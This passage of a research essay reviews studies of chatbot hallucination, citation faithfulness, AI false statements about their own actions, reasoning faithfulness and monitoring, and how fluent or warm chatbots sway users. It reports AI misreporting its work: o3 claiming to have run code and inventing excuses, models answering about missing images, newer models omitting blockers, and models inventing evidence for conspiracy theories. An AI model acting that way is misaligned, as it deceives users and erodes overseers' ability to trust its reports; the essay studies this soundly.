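Search removed most of the invented and garbled references but was much less effective at making the answer match the source. With GPT-5.2, about half the claims still went beyond the cited work. Fan and colleagues note that the assistants couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and most research papers circulate as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to open and summarise. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the types of sources they cited.

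The 30% figure does not generalize to everyday questions, because Fan and colleagues chose subjects on which models do badly and failed a claim if any part of it lacked support or if the reference had the wrong year. The figure also comes from a model released in November 2025. Within each company's range, the more capable models hallucinated less (without search or reasoning, the hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2), so today's best models would probably do better on the same questions.

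### Errors over several turns

In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that the model builds on its own mistakes, because each new reply continues a text that includes the earlier ones. Wrong citations often reappeared. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (about 20%) in later turns.

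For most of the other models the share was far smaller. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 out of 256, or 4%, so repeated references can't account for much of any rise. A model could also build on a mistake without citing the same source again, and this count would not include those cases. Alternatively, the follow-up questions may have been harder. The model playing the user was told to be specific and to build on the earlier conversation, and a second follow-up about a legal case may well be about a detail that few documents mention. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but one could do so by putting the same follow-up question to a model after a correct first answer and after a wrong one.

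In programming, the rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues observed that those conversations tended to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the assistant less opportunity to make things up. So a longer conversation doesn't always make an assistant less reliable, and its reliability seems to depend on what the later questions ask for.

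### Answering from the snippet

The newest evidence, from October 2026, is about an earlier step, whether the assistant opens the page at all. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club, a company's reported figures or the wording on a drug label. Each fact had an old value, which a model might remember, and a new one, which it had to look up. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six set-ups of openly available models the same list of ten search results for each fact.

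Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases with its own search, but in only 9.9% with the fixed list, so how much a model reads depends partly on the search tools it uses. Across the seven set-ups, the share of cases with no page opened ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%.

| What the model did | Out-of-date answers | Answers with a citation that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 1 in 16 (6.4%) |
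| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 1 in 43 (2.3%) |

Walters and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful only if the cited page contradicts the answer. A page that didn't mention the fact would pass, which is partly why these percentages are much lower than HalluHard's. The questions were also far easier, and most models answered over 90% of the open ones correctly. When a model gave an out-of-date answer and cited a source for it, the source usually contradicted the answer (27 of 33 citations), so a user who clicked on the link would have found the right answer there.

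This comparison can't prove that failing to open pages causes the errors, because models may skip pages more often on some kinds of question. A further test by Walters and colleagues gives stronger evidence. On 50 claims about sport, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the Wikipedia page itself, and in all 14 cases it hadn't opened any pages. It made no such errors when the same page was put into the prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, improved less, from 16 errors out of 49 to 8.

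Walters and colleagues examined the internal computation of three of the models to find out why a model might still give the old answer when the current page is in its prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and there are methods for estimating its most likely next word at each layer. The prompt stated that Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle, added his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona, and asked for his club. The prompts for the other players were similar. In the cases that qwen3-8b got wrong, the new club was ahead in some of the upper layers before the old one overtook it at the end. The page had affected the computation, but too weakly to displace the old answer. In gemma-4-31b, the old club led from the start. The researchers only observed these patterns and didn't intervene on them, so the cause is still unknown.

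Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and a stronger one might read more. However, most prompts required a final line in a fixed format that let the model answer "cannot verify". In a separate check, requiring this line reduced Luna's false endorsements by 17.5 percentage points, so Luna probably makes more of these mistakes in ordinary conversation.

### Accurate citations to poor sources

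An assistant can accurately report a page that wasn't worth citing. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both how accurately assistants report pages and whether those pages are worth citing. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, choosing subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, where expertise matters and companies have something to sell. Ten models from five companies each answered every question using web search. Seo and colleagues then downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to assess.

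A language model, gpt-4o-mini, scored each citation for fidelity, meaning how accurately the citing sentence reflected the page, and classified the page by type. A table checked by panels of specialists listed how suitable each type was for each subject. A blog might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. By these standards, 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable one. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the cited pages, and official institutions 17.5%.

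Models that chose suitable sources more often also tended to misrepresent them more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the cited page in 42.3%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misrepresented the page in only 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1%. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the companies' search systems, because models from the same company had similar scores. But each company also trains its own models, so comparing companies can't separate the effect of training from that of search.

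The HalluHard results also suggest that the trade-off may have a simpler cause. Official guidance and research papers tend to be long and full of qualifications, while a blog post often makes one point in plain words. The better sources are therefore harder for a model to report accurately. If that is right, a low rate of misrepresentation is less impressive in a system that cites mostly blogs.

Seo and colleagues also found that the number of citations in an answer is a poor guide to their quality. As citations per answer increased, the share that misrepresented their source fell from 35% to 28%, but the share that pointed to unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%.

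### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

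The EBU (2025) reported in its press release that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated news, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

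The EBU study's figures are percentages of answers, whereas Liu and colleagues counted sentences and citations. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An assistant could therefore do badly in the EBU study even if most of its individual claims were sound. The rate per claim is more useful to a reader who remembers one thing from an answer, while an editor deciding whether to publish the answer would find the rate per answer more useful.

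In their full report, the EBU and BBC describe improvements since the BBC's smaller study earlier in 2025, but they warn against directly comparing the results from all the broadcasters with the BBC's first ones. According to the German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* page, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The 45% figure applies to the assistants as they were in mid-2025, and they have changed a good deal since then.

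### What links do to readers

Seo and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that users rarely open citations. Most readers therefore respond to the presence of a link and to whatever its address suggests, so bad citations can do harm that opening them would mostly prevent.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes from a website where people ask their own questions and compare answers from two search assistants. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the links, because answers with more links can differ in other ways too. But if developers reward a model for winning such votes, it can earn more reward by adding links that don't support its claims.

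In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave participants a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Opening an irrelevant page may have lowered their trust, but participants chose whether to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to click on its links, so the doubt may have come first.

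## False statements about what the system has read, done or experienced

A chatbot's statements about itself are harder to check than a cited answer, which a reader can compare with the linked source. A chatbot may say "I've read your contract" or "I ran the code and it works" to explain the basis for an answer. Checking such a statement requires a record of what the program did, which users seldom see. If the statement is false, the answer may still be correct, but the user has less reason to believe the answer than the statement implies.

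### A chatbot with a child at school

In April 2024 Meta's AI chatbot joined a discussion in a private Facebook group for mothers in Manhattan and wrote that it had a child in the New York City school system. When members challenged it, it posted an apology saying it was a language model with no experiences or children, according to screenshots seen by the Associated Press. The false claim was misleading because a parent's first-hand account is evidence about a school, and the chatbot had no such experience to report.

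Developers have trained chatbots on a lot of text in which people talk about their lives. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how much of it a machine could not truthfully repeat. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and showed crowdworkers a person's remark followed by a reply from a machine called R. They told some crowdworkers to picture R as a friendly humanoid robot and others to picture it as a chatbot from 2027. The crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully give that reply. A reply counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

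| Source of the replies | Rated impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Bookings and other practical tasks (MultiWOZ) | Almost none |
| Listening sympathetically, or asking for charity donations | About 10% each |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | About 14% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Crowdworkers getting to know each other (Multi-Session Chat) | About 30% |
| BlenderBot, a research chatbot, talking to people | About a third |
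| Personas written for chatbots to adopt (PersonaChat) | About half |

The figure for Wizard of Wikipedia is lower than one might expect, since roughly 30% of its wizards' replies contained unsupported opinions, feelings or experiences. Crowdworkers were probably willing to let a machine hold some opinions, though they disagreed with one another about this. Among those who clearly explained a low rating, the most common reason was that machines can't have feelings or preferences.

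These ratings are noisy. Fewer than half of the survey responses passed the quality checks, and each question had only about four ratings. The crowdworkers also judged only whether a claim was possible. A chatbot could in principle have processed a novel last week, so "I read it last week" might pass even if the chatbot had not.

Telling a model that it is an AI did not stop it from making these false statements. Gros and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that described it as an AI assistant, followed by 40 remarks chosen because the original replies to them had scored poorly. About 17% of the largest model's replies still made claims that are impossible for a machine, with a 90% confidence interval of 8% to 25%. Models with around a billion parameters did no worse than one with 175 billion. Because the models are old and the remarks were chosen to be difficult, the 17% figure is weak evidence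 about current assistants.

Gros and colleagues recommend that people who write training conversations should know they are playing a machine. The crowdworkers who edited FaithDial had played one when they made the wizard admit that it couldn't surf. But invented experiences don't always mislead. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to play a Victorian detective isn't deceived when it mentions its landlady.

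### Code that never ran

False claims about actions can be more damaging, because users ask assistants to do real work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly told users that it had run some. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave one that wasn't prime and wrote that it had generated and tested the number in Python. Pressed for an explanation, it first attributed the error to a copying mistake, then wrote that the real prime had been lost when the Python session closed. In another conversation, o3 wrote that it had run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

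OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and reported finishing tasks that it hadn't finished. OpenAI calls this "deception", which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't mention intent. OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version in three situations where an honest reply would report a problem.

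| Situation | Deceptive replies, o3 | Deceptive replies, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task with an obstacle the model couldn't get past | 47% | 17% |
| A question that needed web browsing, with the browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| A question about a chart, with the image removed | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on similar situations, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, so part of the improvement may be specific to those situations. On AbstentionBench, a public test of how often a model declines questions that have no good answer, the score rose only from 44% to 53%.

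### Questions about missing images

The missing-image test, the simplest of the three, uses CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in research papers. OpenAI deleted every chart and kept the questions, so the only sensible reply was that there was no image. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives results for the next two models. Some prompts had strict rules about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", so OpenAI reported results with strict and with lenient rules.

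| Model | Attempted an answer, strict rules | Attempted an answer, lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. This is consistent with the gap of about 35 points between its two results, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 still answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. These figures also aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because the later test counted any attempt at an answer, while the earlier one counted replies that a grader classified as deceptive.

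Files can go missing in ordinary use, even when nobody deletes them. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Pascal Hetzscholdt in 2026, lists some of the causes. An upload can fail, a scanned PDF may contain no machine-readable text, a long file may be cut off, and a link may lead to a login page. If the software doesn't report the failure, the model may be asked to summarise a contract it hasn't received. It can still write a typical summary from the file's name and the user's question.

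OpenAI also estimates how often deception occurs in ordinary use. It put the rate at 4.8% of replies for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5, and later at 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These estimates count other faults too, such as invented facts and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. At a rate of 1.6%, someone who asked ten typical questions a day would get about one such reply a week. A model can do very badly when an image is missing and still do fairly well overall, because most conversations don't involve a missing image.

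The problem has changed form in the newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions are harder to notice than o3's false claim about a MacBook, because the reply contains no false sentence for a user to question.

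### Plausible and faithful explanations

A chatbot can also misreport why it gave an answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. This is different from faithfulness to a document in the prompt. They warn against using people's judgements to measure faithfulness, because people can only judge whether an explanation sounds right.

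Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. If the applicant's income is low, the explanation is plausible and the fact it cites is true. It is still unfaithful, and an applicant who gets a pay rise and reapplies from the same postcode will be rejected again.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model acknowledged using the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before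 answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

This method detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still misdescribe everything else. A model could also answer these questions without writing out much reasoning. On a long calculation, where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, the text is likely to be a better guide to what the model did.

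Newer evaluations often address an easier question, whether a second program can detect a particular behaviour by reading the reasoning. OpenAI calls this monitorability. Across the 13 evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs, so the reasoning is informative even if incomplete. However, GPT-5.4's average score was lower than GPT-5's, a drop OpenAI attributes partly to scoring. In two groups of tests, staff read the cases counted as false alarms and found that the reasoning did discuss the hint, as the monitor had reported. In tests with impossible tasks, the monitor missed somewhat more real cases than it had with GPT-5.

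These results also make the reported rates of deception in ordinary use less certain, because OpenAI estimated the rate for GPT-5.2 by running monitors over the model's reasoning. Such monitors may miss an invented test result if the reasoning contains no sign of it. The true rate could therefore be higher than 1.6%, although monitors can also raise false alarms.

### Steps that readers don't miss

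Readers often overlook a fault even when it is visible on the page. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowdworkers a picture, a short description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers had used GPT-4V to write sound reasoning, then left some of it intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. They asked the crowdworkers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

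| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A crucial premise or step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers detected 39.4% of the omissions and missed about 60%. The 39.4% may overstate how many they noticed, since 15.5% of readers reported an error in reasoning that had none. But a reader who noticed the gap might reasonably have answered no, because a missing step isn't obviously a "factual or logical error". The task was also about moral judgements, where people may fill in a missing premise from their own views without noticing.

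Park and colleagues found that AI models given the same task were also worst at finding omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault when the researchers examined reasoning from six models without planting any errors. The errors that readers are worst at finding may therefore be the ones they meet most often.

The reasoning also varied in tone, from hedged words such as "perhaps" to confident ones such as "obviously". Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. This estimate combines sound and faulty reasoning, so some of the drop could be readers reporting fewer errors that weren't there.

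Park and colleagues had readers look for errors that anyone could in principle find by checking the reasoning against itself, the picture and the description. They did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and an unfaithful explanation can pass all of these checks. In the loan example, a careful applicant would find nothing wrong with the sentence about income.

### Why users can rarely check

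How easily a user can check depends on the kind of claim. Anyone who knows that Meta AI is a program can reject its claim to have a child. A user who has a file can check a claim to have read it, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the file themselves. With code, the user can run the program, but that shows only whether it works, not whether the assistant tested it. Checking an explanation may take an experiment like Anthropic's, which compares many answers with and without a hint, and a user with only one answer and one explanation can't make that comparison.

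Asking the chatbot "Did you really run it?" doesn't solve this, because the reply is also generated text, as it was when a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real. Transluce also pointed out that ChatGPT discards o3's reasoning after each reply. If a user asks in the next message how o3 found a number, the model no longer has a record of the process. The reply can acknowledge this or describe how somebody might have found the number.

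### Proposed causes

A model can make these false statements without intending to deceive. One likely cause is imitation. People who write "I tested this and it works" have usually tested something, but the text doesn't include the test itself. A model trained on such text learns when the sentence tends to appear, and may produce it without having run a test. Transluce suggested that a change of setting could add to the problem, since a model trained with a code tool and then offered without one may still describe using it.

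Post-training can strengthen the habit by rewarding guesses, and OpenAI notes that this can happen even when the model's reasoning shows uncertainty. Deception fell from o3 to GPT-5 after training that rewarded admissions of failure, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in many other ways. There is stronger evidence for another cause, conflicting instructions. When OpenAI relaxed the format rules for GPT-5.2 without changing the model, attempted answers fell from 88.8% to 54%.

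The remedy depends on the cause. If a model's reasoning gives no sign that a file is missing, the software that handles uploads could add a warning to the model's input. If the reasoning already mentions that the file is missing but the reply summarises it anyway, a warning would add nothing, so the developer has to change what training rewards.

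## How fluent conversation raises users' trust

The psychological part of the stochastic parrots argument is that readers supply the meaning in a program's text and then trust that text. This could apply to any program that writes readable sentences, and the earliest evidence for it is much older than language models.

### ELIZA's borrowed sentences

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. It might answer "I am worried about my exam" with "How long have you been worried about your exam?" When it found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on". These rules were enough to fool many users, according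 to Pantsar and Fabry (2024) in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*.

ELIZA is good evidence that readers supply meaning, because hardly anyone would say that a list of keywords understands what users type. It is weaker evidence about whether users trust a system's factual claims. ELIZA imitated a therapist and mostly asked questions, so it gave users little to believe or act on, and much of the sense in its replies came from what they had just typed.

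### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

Psychologists have a more direct account of how style could affect belief, based on "processing fluency", or how easily a person takes in information. Experiments have found that people judge statements to be true more often when the statements are easier to read. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts this "truth effect" among the reasons a chatbot's false statements can feel like deliberate deception.

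The usual explanation is that people mistake the ease of reading something clearly presented for the ease of reading something familiar. A statement is easier to read if someone has met it before, and statements that come up often are more likely to be true than ones that never do, so ease is a rough but useful sign of truth. But clear print and simple wording also make a statement easier to read, without making it more likely to be true. A quiz contestant who half remembers that Vaduz is the capital of Liechtenstein may feel a little surer of it in bold black type than in pale grey.

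It is unclear how far this effect applies to chatbots. It concerns short, separate statements, some easier to read than others. If a chatbot's replies are all equally easy to read, ease can't make one more believable than another, although it might make them all more believable than they should be. A conversation also gives the reader much more to judge by, including reasons, examples and answers to objections.

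In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's prose with human prose on the same subjects. They showed 606 people four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each person read two texts taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles and two written by ChatGPT at about the same length. Some people saw the texts in a picture of ChatGPT's interface, some in a picture of a Wikipedia page, and some as plain text.

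Huschens and colleagues found that participants rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but not as more competent or trustworthy. The interface made no difference to credibility either. This counts against the idea that better style automatically earns more trust, and the sample was large enough to detect a small effect. However, Wikipedia's openings are already easy to read, so the difference in clarity may have been too small to matter. The researchers also found no major mistakes in ChatGPT's texts, so it was reasonable to trust both equally, and the study can't show how trust changes when the clearer text is wrong.

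### Advisers that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used false advice and measured reliance as well as opinions. In each of their four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was about the day on which a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half the size it will be on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and the wrong option was day 5.

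Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which option to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Over the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and on the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

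The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest results. The researchers assigned feedback at random. For the fifth question, they used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong option. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an option as correct. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

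| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback were far more likely to accept false advice from an adviser that had been right until then. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Nearly half the students who got no feedback and whose adviser had been wrong all four times still followed its advice and gave up an answer they had been almost certain of.

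People deferred to the adviser even more often when they were unsure. The first experiment, which included feedback, ended with a question on which the participant had little confidence. On that question, 95% of people agreed with the adviser after it had given four right answers, and 61% did after four wrong ones. Some of this agreement is guesswork, because Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. In the second experiment, without feedback, people agreed with the adviser about 90% of the time, whatever its record.

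People tended to rely heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, rather than starting out wary and gaining trust as it proved reliable, as Jones and colleagues had expected. Their reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors, and even then their opinions changed more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, people who had dealt with the always-wrong adviser gave it 2.5 out of 7 for whether they would follow its advice in real life, though 61% of them had just followed it.

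Students without feedback could partly tell the adviser's true answers from its false ones. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But those who had rejected a false answer didn't become more sceptical of the adviser, perhaps because they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

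These experiments measure persuasion by deliberately false advice rather than by accidental hallucinations. An assistant that is free to choose its answer will usually be right on questions like these, and might sound less certain when it doesn't know. Participants also had little defence against false advice, since they had agreed not to look anything up and earned nothing extra for being right. However, the instructions did warn them that the adviser might be wrong, which is easier to overlook in ordinary use.

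### Human advisers and one-line hints

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and assigned each an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Over all five questions, people agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser argued for what the person already thought. When the adviser disagreed with the person on the very first question, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%.

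The researchers had called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 realised that it was an AI. Bender and colleagues describe the habit of imagining an author behind the words as automatic, so it might persist even in people who know the words came from a machine. Knowing that the adviser was a machine didn't stop people from following its advice, and they followed it more readily than they followed a person's.

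Users may have had good reasons to trust GPT-5. It used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for human advisers. When the assigned answer was true, GPT-5 still said something false in about 5% of conversations, usually an incorrect detail in an otherwise sound argument. Human advisers did so in 35%, and one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. Because its arguments were better, its messages longer and its prose smoother, the comparison with human advisers can't show which of these differences mattered.

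Comparing the one-line hints with the conversations partly separates the effect of easy reading from the effects of conversation's other features. The hints named the correct answer in one easy sentence and carried an AI label, yet they changed only 17% of answers on the last question, compared with 42% for conversations. Conversations added explanations, length, friendliness and replies to the student's own points.

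Conversation could also help people resist false answers. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI advisers succeeded more often with true answers than with false ones, by about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% sure of their own answer and about one point among those who had been 50% sure. With bare hints there was no such advantage. People who ask a chatbot a question are usually closer to 50% sure. It seems that someone who knows a subject fairly well can find the fault in a false argument but has nothing to examine in a bare assertion.

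Describing oneself as an expert in physics, logic or probability gave no protection. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### The same model with different claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model's persuasiveness comes mostly from its fluency. If it did, what a fluent model says shouldn't matter much. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories as false.

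In the second experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

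In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues also instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect of arguing against the theories barely changed. They didn't measure how well the replies read, but the same model wrote them, so the style probably changed much less than the claims did.

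Under this instruction, the model failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell in those conversations. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect, so losing the false evidence seems to have mattered too. GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without the added instruction. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was meant to promote and lowered belief by 14 points.

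Accurate claims can still mislead. In the second experiment, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points on average. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless. Checking a chatbot's answer one sentence at a time can therefore miss the problem, because sources may support every sentence but not the conclusion.

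People who trusted AI more tended to move further, in either direction. Frequent users of AI moved less. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that trust starts high and falls as people experience errors, though frequent users may differ in other ways too. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference.

It is less clear that people liked the misleading model better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments slightly stronger than those of the model that argued against the theories (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only the conversations where the model followed its instructions, the model that argued against the theories got higher ratings.

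Changes in belief carried over only partly into behaviour. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. When a model argued for a theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People apparently want better reasons to say something in public than to think privately that it might be true.

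### Emojis and wrong answers

A friendly manner could also raise trust. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, with links to sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further or look anywhere else, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

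About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Because only the manner changed, the study tests the effect of style more cleanly than a comparison between a chatbot and a person would.

The warm version of the chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. A participant who agreed with half of the neutral version's wrong answers would agree with about two thirds of the warm version's. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked an answer or on how many questions they got right.

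Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers (p = 0.030). But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a warm manner makes people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the effect across all answers wasn't significant. Some of the "wrong" answers were also debatable. For example, the chatbot could say that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, when Estonia gave it a legal basis. The researchers marked that as an error because they counted only France's formal recognition in 2009.

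The earlier findings on warmth that Yazan and colleagues review are mixed. In one study, warmth didn't make people more willing to accept chatbots. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which people also trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when the chatbots were wrong. But in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. Politeness is different from warmth, and it may leave users freer to disagree.

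### Habits of checking

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, existing differences between participants had a much larger effect on checking than the chatbot's style did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

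In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used the replies to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who let more errors through tended to skip the task's instructions and paste in whole sections of the replies. Some of them asked the chatbot about a doubtful point but then accepted the error anyway. These habits were associated with overreliance, but the study doesn't show whether changing them would help.

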